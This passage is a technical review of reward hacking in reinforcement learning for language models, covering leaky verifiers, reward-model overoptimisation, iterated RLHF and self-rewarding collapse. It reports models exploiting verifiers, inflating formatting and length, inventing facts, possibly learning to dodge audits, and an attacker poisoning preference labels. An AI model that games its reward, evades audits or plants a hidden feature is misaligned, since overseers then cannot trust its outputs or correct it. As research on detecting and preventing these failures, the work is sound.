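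Models also learn to exploit verifiers that nobody has deliberately weakened. Gupta and Joshi cite cases involving LLM judges, models that score reasoning steps, and a rule-based logic checker. In some of them, true performance collapsed while the reward stayed high. Other models never found the verifier's weakness, and repeated runs of one set-up could end differently.

### Test suites that accept wrong programs

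Unit tests repeat their errors, since a wrong program that passes them once will pass every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) describes a preregistered experiment that tested whether these repeated errors harm training. Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and thresholds before the data existed.

Two sets of five runs trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 MBPP problems for 400 steps. One set used the original tests, about three per problem, and the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang scored all the trained models on 292 held-out problems, using the larger kind of test suite.

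The weak tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training, but the models trained with them were only 0.20 points worse on the new problems. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on that difference was 0.75 points, within the preregistered margin of 1.5 points.

The result is less reassuring given that both sets of models gained only about 2 points over the untrained model, averaged over the new problems. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain, and the margin of 1.5 points would be about three quarters of it. An experiment with larger gains from training would better show how much harm weak tests can do.

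The share of rewarded programs that were false positives didn't grow during training. It was 45.9 per cent on problems where an earlier check had found weak tests and 2.1 per cent on the others. That check sampled 16 programs per problem from the model before training and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false positives that later earned rewards, so a developer could find most of the problems with weak tests in advance.

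The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, which suggests that training with weak tests left old errors in place rather than adding new ones. This fits the difference between test suites and trigger words. A wrong program that passes the tests for one problem rarely passes those for another, so the models had no general trick to learn.

Zhang checked all 2,821 false positives and judged 47.6 per cent to be wrong programs. The rest failed the larger suite for other reasons, such as faulty tests or time limits. Two other small models gave broadly similar results, but something that transfers between problems could still appear with larger models and longer training.

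### When a wrong mark speeds up learning

Some incorrect rewards help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified policy in which the push on an answer is its probability multiplied by its advantage. A mediocre answer that the policy already gives often can therefore gain far more probability than an excellent one it rarely gives.

Suppose a policy gives a useless answer 55 per cent of the time, a half-right answer 44 per cent of the time and a fully right answer 1 per cent of the time. Their true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the average reward is 0.23. The pushes on the two better answers are

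- half right: 0.44 · (0.5 − 0.23) = 0.119
- fully right: 0.01 · (1 − 0.23) = 0.008

The half-right answer gets about 15 times as much push as the fully right one. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can get stuck near such answers for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward wrongly gives the half-right answer no credit, the average reward falls to 0.01. The half-right answer then becomes less likely, and the push on the fully right answer rises slightly to 0.0099.

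There is good reason to be careful with partial credit, such as a reward for the share of tests passed. Shang and colleagues find that it can slow learning when the policy is much more likely to produce partly right answers than fully right ones, but their proofs cover one prompt and assume exact gradients. If the policy almost never gives a fully right answer, removing partial credit could leave it with very few rewards to learn from.

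Other errors make little difference. A wrong score for an answer that the policy hardly ever gives has almost no effect, at least at first. A wrong score below the policy's average reward at the start of training is also usually harmless, unless the answer deserved the highest score.

### Improvement from random rewards

Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, even though a reward that ignores the answer has a J of zero and shouldn't teach a policy anything. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on a newer competition, AIME 2025.

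One explanation is clipping, a rule that limits how far a single update can raise or lower a token's probability. If the limit is 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 1 per cent reaches the upper limit at 1.2 per cent, but a token at 90 per cent can never reach it, because that would require a probability of 108 per cent. Random rewards could therefore strengthen what a model already tends to write. This Qwen model already tended to reason in the style of computer code, which may have helped it solve the problems.

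A second explanation is that the model's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The evidence is strong for MATH-500, but it doesn't show how a random reward would make the model produce memorised answers.

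The third explanation attributes the gains to the model's strength. Its proponents calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and report gains on models outside the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

An improvement after training with a poor verifier doesn't prove that the policy learned anything from the verifier's marks. A run with random rewards would be a useful control. Rad and colleagues' runs with J at zero were close to such a control, and accuracy rose by only 0.6 points in them, so their larger gains probably came from the marks.

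### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know how often a verifier errs, they can adjust the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two methods. Both assume that errors depend only on whether the answer is right. The first, called backward correction, replaces each reward with

(reward − FPR) / J

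With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, an accepted answer gets 1.125 and a rejected one gets −0.125. The averages then match those of a perfect verifier:

- right answers: 0.9 · 1.125 − 0.1 · 0.125 = 1
- wrong answers: 0.1 · 1.125 − 0.9 · 0.125 = 0

The corrected rewards become erratic as J gets smaller. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, they would be 5.5 and −4.5, and a few unlucky marks could outweigh many good ones.

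The second method, forward correction, avoids dividing by J and needs only the false-negative rate, FNR. It weights accepted answers by FNR and rejected answers by FNR − 1, which are 0.1 and −0.9 for the same verifier. The average weight is then 0 for right answers and −0.8, or −J, for wrong answers, so the policy moves away from wrong answers.

To estimate the FNR during training, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of rejected answers to a small LLM verifier. Suppose a rule-based checker accepts 300 of 1,000 answers, all of them right, and rejects 700. If the LLM checks 70 of the rejected answers and finds 7 right, about 70 of the 700 are probably right, and the FNR is 70/370, or 19 per cent. But the estimate depends on the LLM's accuracy. If it also accepted a tenth of the 63 wrong answers in the sample, the estimate would rise to about 31 per cent.

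GRPO's normalisation would cancel a backward correction applied to the rewards beforehand. For example, in a group of four answers with one accepted, the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 and the corrected rewards 1.125, −0.125, −0.125, −0.125 produce the same advantages. Cai and colleagues therefore insert the corrected values after normalisation.

Random errors shrink the average update by a factor of J but don't change its direction, so Egashira and colleagues describe correcting for them as effectively a change in the learning rate. The correction could still matter when there is a KL penalty, because a weaker reward then lowers the accuracy at which the policy settles.

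The reported gains vary widely. Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with forward correction and 20.4 without it in a test where artificial false negatives depended on the answer's format. With real verifiers, the methods of Cai and colleagues added 1.2 to 2.8 points to the results obtained with a rule-based checker. In another study, the simpler method of letting a small LLM overturn a rule-based checker's rejections added a similar 2.6 to 2.8 points but made each training step take 6 per cent longer.

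Forward correction failed when the answer keys contained a model's own mistakes, even though the researchers supplied the true error rates. J is negative on a problem with a wrong key, and an average rate for the whole dataset doesn't identify those problems, so someone has to recheck the keys. For weak test suites, the check on sampled programs shows which ones to repair first. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst suites in the MBPP experiment would remove about half of the false positives that earned rewards.

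Nobody seems to have tested either correction against errors that a policy learns to trigger. For those errors, Egashira and colleagues tried switching to a perfect verifier at regular intervals. Using it on one step in ten largely removed the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it on half the steps. In most cases the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so the policy learned only from the steps with the perfect verifier.

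## Learned reward models and repeated retraining

A verifier needs an answer key or a set of tests, and neither exists for tasks such as writing a letter of condolence or giving advice about changing jobs. For these tasks, developers use a reward model trained on preference judgments. It scores answers on a scale rather than as pass or fail, so two error rates and a simple condition like J above zero can't fully describe its mistakes.

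### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₀) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₀) − r(x, y₁)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to minimise the average of

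−log P(the preferred answer wins)

This loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so a feature that adds the same amount to both scores cancels out. If both answers have headings, for example, the comparison provides almost no information about how much headings should affect a score.

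The answers being compared usually come from the model that the developers have just fine-tuned on example answers. Suppose readers prefer longer answers up to about 300 words and dislike padding beyond that, but this model rarely writes more than 250 words. A reward model that scores longer answers higher will predict nearly all of the readers' choices correctly. Reinforcement learning may then push the policy to write 800-word answers, where the rule is wrong and the training data has no comparisons to correct it.

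More comparisons of the starting policy's answers may not make the reward model accurate on later ones. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly. Training finds the best approximation for the starting policy's answers, which is generally not the best one for the answers the policy gives later. This mismatch would remain even with unlimited comparisons from the starting policy.

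### How the true reward rises and falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human judgments would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced them. The researchers used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimised the policy against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

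They measured distance with the KL divergence, which averages a log ratio over the new policy's answers:

D_KL(π ‖ π_init) = E[log(π(y | x) / π_init(y | x))]

If a policy gives only answers that together had a 10% probability under the original model, and makes each one ten times as likely, its divergence from that model is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3 nats. Gao and colleagues express their results in terms of d, the square root of this divergence.

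One way to optimise needs no training of the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The divergence is then log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. The gold reward followed one curve for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

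Here R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. (This β has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty.)

The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at

d = α / (2β), where R = α² / (4β)

The gain falls to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples per question. It would fall to zero at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further, and its curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

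Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it still fit when they checked it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gold scores for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, so the larger policy did not overoptimise more.

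Random error alone would not produce these peaks. If the proxy reward were the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise were normally distributed with the same variance, the true reward would rise by half a point on average for each point gained in proxy reward, and would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall after the peaks mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

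Direct methods such as DPO, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fitted these methods' results, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

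### Longer answers and more headings

The curves show how much quality a policy loses but not which habits replace it. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, traced the habits in small Qwen and Llama policies, each trained against a Qwen and a Llama reward model of nearly equal accuracy. Two larger reward models supplied the gold score. The researchers put all scores on a common scale and calculated the share of the proxy gain that was not real:

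1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward)

They call the unreal part "rent", an economists' term for income that reflects no added value. To measure how much of it came from formatting, they removed the formatting from answers without changing the words, then scored the answers again. To measure how much came from length, they compared answers of different lengths to the same prompt.

| Policy | Reward model | Proxy gain that was not real (%) | Part linked to formatting (%) | Part linked to length (%) |
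|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 41 | 35 | 22 |
| Qwen | Llama | 43 | 4 or less | 30 |
| Llama | Qwen | 61 | 8 | 14 |
| Llama | Llama | 66 | 4 or less | 22 |

The last two columns are shares of the unreal gain, and they overlap because formatted answers tend to be longer. The length figures are only correlations. Still, answers from the Qwen policy grew from 218 to 847 tokens when it trained against the Llama reward model.

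The policies learned to exploit formatting during training. For the Qwen policy paired with the Qwen reward model, formatting accounted for none of the unreal gain at step 100 but 35 per cent of it at step 600. Best-of-n sampling, which only selects among the starting model's answers, showed no such effect.

Removing headings and shortening answers would still leave at least half of the unreal gain. Some of that remainder came from how the policies handled facts. Wang, Du and colleagues asked the policies about studies, towns and companies that don't exist. Policies trained against the Qwen reward model invented details in 97 to 100 per cent of cases, up from 83 and 95 per cent before training. Those trained against the Llama reward model invented details in only 17 and 30 per cent of cases, but they left 67 and 98 per cent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, mostly explaining how to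 look up the answer instead.

The reward models' scores explain the difference. The Qwen reward model scored invented details higher than honest uncertainty, while the Llama reward model scored deflection higher after training. A third fault, agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion, hardly changed. Neither reward model penalised it or gave it extra reward. A fault that a reward model neither penalises nor rewards can therefore stay at its old level, while one that raises the score is likely to spread.

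These were small models, but formatting also increased in larger public ones. In Tülu 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B, the rate of formatting rose by 24, 23 and 15 percentage points during preference training. It stayed level in the next stage, which used verifiable rewards.

### Retraining the reward model between rounds

If the reward model fails on answers it has never seen, the obvious repair is to collect judgments on those answers. Iterated RLHF does this in rounds:

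1. The current policy writes two answers to each prompt.
2. People, or a model standing in for them, choose the better answer in each pair.
3. A new reward model trains on these choices, with or without those from earlier rounds.
4. A policy trains against the new reward model. It can start from the original fine-tuned model, from the latest policy or from a mixture of the two.
5. The new policy writes the answers for the next round.

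Gao and colleagues calculated what their curve for reinforcement learning implies for this procedure. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, the extra gain over a single round is

βd · log k

Going from one round to four would add as much as going from four to sixteen. Gao and colleagues did not test this calculation, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up across rounds.

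Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF and compared design choices at each step. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their main proxy reward models had 70 million. A 7-billion-parameter model replaced human judges and provided the "gold" score. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the policy's divergence from the original model passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model stayed above that level at the same divergence. Most methods improved little after the third round, and all of them still showed some overoptimisation.

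Training the reward model on every comparison from every round worked best. By the fourth round this gave it four times as much data, which probably explains much of the advantage. Fresh answers also helped, since reward models trained only on the latest comparisons did much better than in the first round without more data.

Averaging the scores or weights of reward models from different rounds worked only about as well as using the latest model alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked nearly as well as keeping all the data.

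Recovery from early overoptimisation depended most on which policy each round started from. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model each time was the most reliable option. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth, even though their reward models had trained on new comparisons. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. If a policy gives nearly the same answer every time, reinforcement learning has few alternatives to strengthen.

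Starting from a mixture of old and new weights gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover. A developer who repairs a reward model should probably also return to a policy from before it overoptimised, even though this discards anything useful the policy has learned since. These models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones may recover more easily.

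### When the policy shapes its next scorer

Iterated RLHF also lets the policy influence its own future scores, because its answers become the reward model's next training data. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, model this as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model then adapts to its answers. They show that a policy that took the adaptation into account would maximise not r(x, y) alone but

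r(x, y) + ⟨ḡ, I(x, y)⟩

I(x, y) is the shift in the reward model's weights caused by giving answer y slightly more importance in its training data. The vector ḡ describes how the policy's average reward responds to changes in those weights. Their product is therefore the answer's effect on the policy's future rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning omits this term and treats the reward model as fixed.

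Gauthier and colleagues argue that leaving it out can lead to "alignment collapse", in which the policy exploits an error and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces the error. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes a similar process in which policies and their scorers come to share the same blind spots.

It isn't obvious why honest judgments on bad answers would reinforce an error. The reward model may be too simple, so that correcting it in one place creates a mistake elsewhere. For example, if it can only raise or lower scores in proportion to an answer's length, correcting a preference for long answers might make it favour very short ones. Another possible explanation is that features shared by both answers cancel out in the Bradley–Terry formula. Once every answer has needless headings, comparisons between them provide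 little evidence against headings, which is a good reason to keep older data. The second explanation doesn't apply to the experiments by Gauthier and colleagues, where one answer in each pair came from a fixed model.

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds an approximation of the missing term to the reward. With a reward model that learns from numerical ratings, the correction is

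−γ · (r − U) · ‖∇r‖²

U is the true value of the answer, so r − U is how much the reward model overrates it. ‖∇r‖² measures how strongly the score responds to changes in the reward model's weights, and γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose answer A scores 8 but is worth 5, answer B scores 7 and is worth 7, and γ‖∇r‖² is 0.5 for both. The correction lowers A to 6.5 and leaves B at 7, so the policy moves towards B.

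A developer who knew U could train on it directly, so Gauthier and colleagues also propose a "lookahead" version, which estimates the error from the change between two successive versions of the reward model. If the latest retraining lowered an answer's score, the method lowers it further, on the assumption that it is still too high.

The approximation may be safer than the exact theory because it directly penalises overrated answers. The exact term favours answers that raise the policy's future scores, whether or not those scores are deserved, so a policy that looked ahead could in principle learn to mislead its scorer. Gauthier and colleagues describe such a policy as self-correcting, but that depends on retraining bringing the scores closer to the truth.

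The first test of FPO was a simulation in which the policy had to find a point in ten dimensions and a small neural network scored its attempts. Each round added 5 attempts, and the network trained on the latest 50, so each attempt dropped out after ten rounds. With standard training, the policy approached the target and then drifted away. With a version of FPO that used the true values, it reached the target. Collapse was especially likely when the network was too small to represent the true values, and a larger network substantially improved the standard method.

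The second experiment used Llama-3.2-1B as the policy and ran for 500 rounds. In each round the policy wrote eight candidate answers, the method selected one, and the policy trained to imitate it. Another LLM then compared how the final models answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins excluding ties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
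| FPO with true preferences, against standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2 |
| Lookahead FPO, against standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6 |

The first comparison favours FPO because this version of FPO used the simulated human preferences to choose among the candidates, and the standard method didn't. The lookahead result is a fairer guide to practice, but the evidence is weak. Its one-sided p-value is 0.029 (about 0.057 two-sided), and the test doesn't account for differences between training runs. The main comparison also doesn't show that standard training made the model worse, because it compares the methods with each other and not with the starting model.

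Wolf and colleagues found that scores usually improved from round to round, while Gauthier and colleagues warn of collapse. Their different set-ups may explain this. The most reliable method in Wolf and colleagues' tests kept all the comparisons, trained a fresh reward model each round and restarted the policy. Gauthier and colleagues' simulation had a short memory and never restarted the policy, and their Llama experiment updated only the final layer of the reward model. Collapse is a risk under such conditions, but these experiments don't show that iterated RLHF generally leads to it.

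### Limiting how far the policy moves

The KL penalty keeps a policy near the answers on which its reward model is most accurate. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a stronger penalty did not raise the gold reward at a given divergence, so its effect resembled stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Stopping early can still prevent harm. In experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues, the gold reward mostly levelled off and fell by no more than 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. They attribute this to the penalty. In single runs, the fall was 0.067 with a very weak penalty and at most 0.007 with stronger ones.

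How far a policy can safely move depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that no policy can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, raising M from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the second limit, set by the data, by only 11 per cent, and raises the divergence at which the two limits are equal from 9.9 to 12.2 nats.

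The proof treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, which isn't true of real answers. Even so, Aouad and colleagues report that the predicted pattern explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in tests with real language models, which used best-of-n sampling and a similar method of reweighting answers. Reinforcement learning needs far more divergence for the same gain, so a limit of 10 or 12 nats isn't suitable for it.

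### Several reward models and occasional audits

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and uses the average or, more cautiously, the lowest score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed this for RLHF, but according to Wolf and colleagues, simple averaging brought only limited improvement there. As with voting, an ensemble can remove only errors that its members don't share, and reward models built on the same pretrained model tend to make the same errors.

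The reward models in the rent-seeking experiments illustrate both cases. For the Qwen policy's original answers, the Qwen reward model gave extra reward for invented details and the Llama reward model did not, so averaging their scores would halve the incentive to invent. But both models gave an answer about the same score whether or not it agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, so averaging would not make the mistake easier to detect.

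A developer who has a scorer that is more accurate than the reward model but slower can use it to audit a sample of answers during training. Wang, Du and colleagues replaced the reward model's score with the slower scorer's on audited answers, and subtracted a penalty if the reward model had overrated the answer by an unusual amount. They held the product of the audit rate and the penalty rate constant, so more frequent audits came with lighter penalties. Under this constraint, raising the audit rate from 2 to 20 per cent improved the policy's win rate by about 4 points, while rare audits with heavy penalties were barely better than no audits.

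They interpret this as a sign that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Ten times as many audits also give the policy ten times as many accurate rewards, which is a simpler explanation and may account for part of the effect. When the audits targeted answers above a fixed threshold, slightly more answers than expected fell just below it, so the policy may have begun to learn how to avoid audits.

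### Reweighting old comparisons

Collecting new judgments every round is expensive. Off-policy correction reuses the old comparisons but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. Ackermann and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by

(π_now(winner) · π_now(loser)) / (π_start(winner) · π_start(loser))

If both answers have become three times as likely, the pair counts nine times as much. The reward model then fits the policy's current answers more closely, but fits answers the policy no longer gives less closely. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model at intervals during reinforcement learning and report better policies than standard RLHF produces on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

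The weights can become extreme. If a policy makes each token of a 300-token answer 2 per cent more likely, the whole answer becomes 380 times as likely, and a pair of such answers would get a weight of about 145,000. A few pairs would dominate training. The paper's bound on the reward model's error also grows in proportion to the largest weight. Raising the weights to a power below 1 evens them out but makes the correction less exact.

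Reweighting also can't supply missing evidence. If the starting policy never wrote an 800-word answer, no weighting of the old pairs can show how people would judge one. The method seems best suited to moderate changes in the policy, while larger changes seem to need new human judgments.

### Forecasting the effect of an edit

Developers who discover a bias often edit the reward model, for instance by lowering its scores for headings, and then have to train a policy to see whether the edit worked. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, propose a cheaper test. The developer samples about 16 answers per prompt from the current policy, scores them with the old and new reward models and calculates

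predicted change in a feature = κ · Cov(feature, new score − old score)

The covariance is calculated across answers to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts. κ reflects how far training will move the policy. Suppose four answers to a prompt contain 0, 0, 10 and 10 list items, and the edit changes their scores by +0.2, 0, −0.3 and −0.5, respectively. The covariance is −1.25, so training should make lists rarer.

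The researchers fixed their forecasts before training and then ran 54 training runs with edited reward models. In the main analysis, the method correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which it had made a consistent forecast, and it explained 82 per cent of the variation in headings, list markers and length. An alternative forecast, based on how much the score fell when a feature was deleted, explained only 50 per cent. The alternative missed most of the change in length because an edit aimed at headings also changes the scores of the longer answers that tend to contain them.

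The main analysis excluded two of the eight edited reward models, under a rule set in advance, because answer length had grown out of control. In those two runs, 48 and 30 per cent of answers reached the maximum length. Developers would especially want warning of such failures, so excluding them makes the 82 per cent figure overstate how dependable the method would be in practice.

Forecasting whether an edit would reduce overoptimisation was harder. For the first 30 steps, the method ranked the edits almost perfectly by their effect on the gap between proxy and gold reward (rank correlation 0.94). By steps 160 to 200, the correlation had fallen to −0.77, so the edits that had looked best at first tended to turn out worst. A short trial run would have misled a developer in the same way. The policies moved furthest after edits that lowered the score for headings, but a later test did not confirm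 that this movement itself reduced quality.

The ranking held when the researchers tried three other reward models, all trained on more data than the original and one from another model family. All three reduced the gap early in training, but headings, lists and length still increased. A better reward model can therefore improve answers overall while still encouraging a known bias.

The same experiments show why adjusting the KL penalty is a poor way to remove such a bias. Wang, Zhang and colleagues raised the scores for formatting and trained policies with different penalties. Formatting initially increased at about the same speed under every penalty. Quadrupling the penalty reduced the eventual increase by about half, while theory predicts a reduction of three quarters for a fully trained policy. These results all come from one policy of 1.7 billion parameters, so larger models might respond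 differently.

### Planted preferences

Wang, Zhang and colleagues edited their reward models by changing the labels on selected training pairs, which they describe as a controlled form of data poisoning. An attacker who can add or alter preference judgments could secretly do the same to raise the score of a chosen feature, and reinforcement learning would then train the policy to produce it. Accidental biases towards headings or length reach the policy in the same way.

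However, an attacker can choose a feature that rarely appears in ordinary tests, so high average accuracy on held-out comparisons offers little protection. Comparing a new reward model with a trusted older one on the policy's answers could reveal some planted changes, but only if the sample includes answers with the chosen feature. Developers therefore also need to know who supplied each judgment and have other people recheck some of the judgments.

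## When a model's outputs train its successors

In November 2025, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) attributes the increases to a reward for a playful style. It suggests that the pattern then grew because later training reused the models' own outputs.

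### The reward behind the goblins

ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions told the model to be playful. OpenAI used a dedicated reward to train its models to follow these instructions. It audited this reward by comparing outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the outputs with these words tended to score higher.

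Responses with the Nerdy personality made up only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as a response without that personality. The reward applied only to outputs written under the Nerdy prompt, yet during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in outputs written without that prompt.

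OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI responded by adding an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction as "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

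OpenAI measured how often creature words appeared, which outputs the Nerdy reward favoured, and how mentions rose with and without the prompt. It inferred that the Nerdy reward also caused the rise without the prompt. This is plausible because the same weights produce all of a model's answers. But a second reward that favoured creature words everywhere could also have caused both rises. Training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward would help settle the question, but OpenAI reports no such run.

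The feedback loop is also an inference. In OpenAI's account, the reward makes the words more common in rollouts, some of those rollouts become fine-tuning examples, and fine-tuning on them makes the words even more common. The search of GPT-5.5's data found such examples, but it doesn't show how much they contributed, because GPT-5.5 may also have been trained with the faulty reward itself.

### The loop in numbers

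A trait can spread quickly when developers train each model on selected outputs from the previous one. Suppose 1 per cent of the first model's outputs have some trait, and each round of selection and training doubles the odds of the trait. The odds rise from 1 to 99 to 32 to 99 after five generations, so 24 per cent of outputs then have the trait.

Now suppose that half of each generation's training data is fresh text, in which the trait stays at 1 per cent. If p is the present share, the next one is

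next p = ½ · 0.01 + ½ · 2p/(1 + p)

The share then settles near 7 per cent.

| Generation | No fresh data (%) | Half fresh data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 24.4 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 91.2 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 99.99 | 6.7 |
| Eventually | 100 | 7.3 |

These numbers are only illustrative. OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to fit such a model, and real selection would vary in strength between generations.

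How common the trait becomes depends heavily on the share of fresh data. The trait settles at 1.5 per cent with three quarters fresh data, 51 per cent with a quarter and 80 per cent with a tenth. While the trait is rare, selection roughly doubles its frequency and fresh data dilutes it, so each generation multiplies its frequency by about 2(1 − f), where f is the fresh share. A rare trait can become common when this multiplier is above 1, but stays close to its level in the fresh data when the multiplier is below 1. With half fresh data the multiplier is 1, which is why the trait climbs so slowly in the right-hand column.

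Removing the reward stops the trait from growing but doesn't undo the growth so far. If the reward were removed when the trait had reached 24 per cent, and all the training data came from the previous model, the share would stay at 24 per cent. If half the data were fresh, it would fall to about 13, 7 and 4 per cent over the next three generations. OpenAI therefore had good reason to filter its training data as well as remove the reward.

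### Models that mark their own answers

A self-rewarding model judges its own answers, which avoids the need for human labels or a separate reward model. The judgments and the answers come from the same weights, so the same mistake can affect both. Training on the judgments then changes both how the model answers and how it judges. By contrast, retraining a separate reward model on new human judgments at least adds evidence from outside the model.

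One version rewards agreement instead of asking the model for a verdict. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) calls its method Self-Rewarded Training.

1. The policy writes 32 solutions to a mathematics problem.
2. The most common final answer becomes the label.
3. Solutions with that answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.
4. The algorithm updates the policy and repeats the process with new problems.

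They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on three sets of problems and tested it on three competitions outside the training data. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. Trained on two of the sets, it matched a model trained with the correct answers. On the third and hardest set, DAPO, it reached about 75 per cent of that model's final performance.

Accuracy on DAPO peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the self-assigned reward jumped. The model had begun writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. If all 32 solutions to every problem give "7" as the final answer, each one agrees with the majority and gets full reward. Training with correct answers kept improving the policy over the same period.

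*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single prompt, rewarding the majority answer drives a model towards whichever answer it already gives most often. If a model answers 12 to a problem 40 per cent of the time and gives the correct answer, 15, only 35 per cent of the time, 12 will usually win the vote, and training will eventually make it the only answer.

This makes the early gains hard to explain, since a model could only become more certain of the answers it already favoured. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that the explanation doesn't lie in any single prompt. Each training step combines the updates from many prompts and changes weights that all of them share. With batches of 64 to 128 prompts, a prompt's own update accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output for that prompt.

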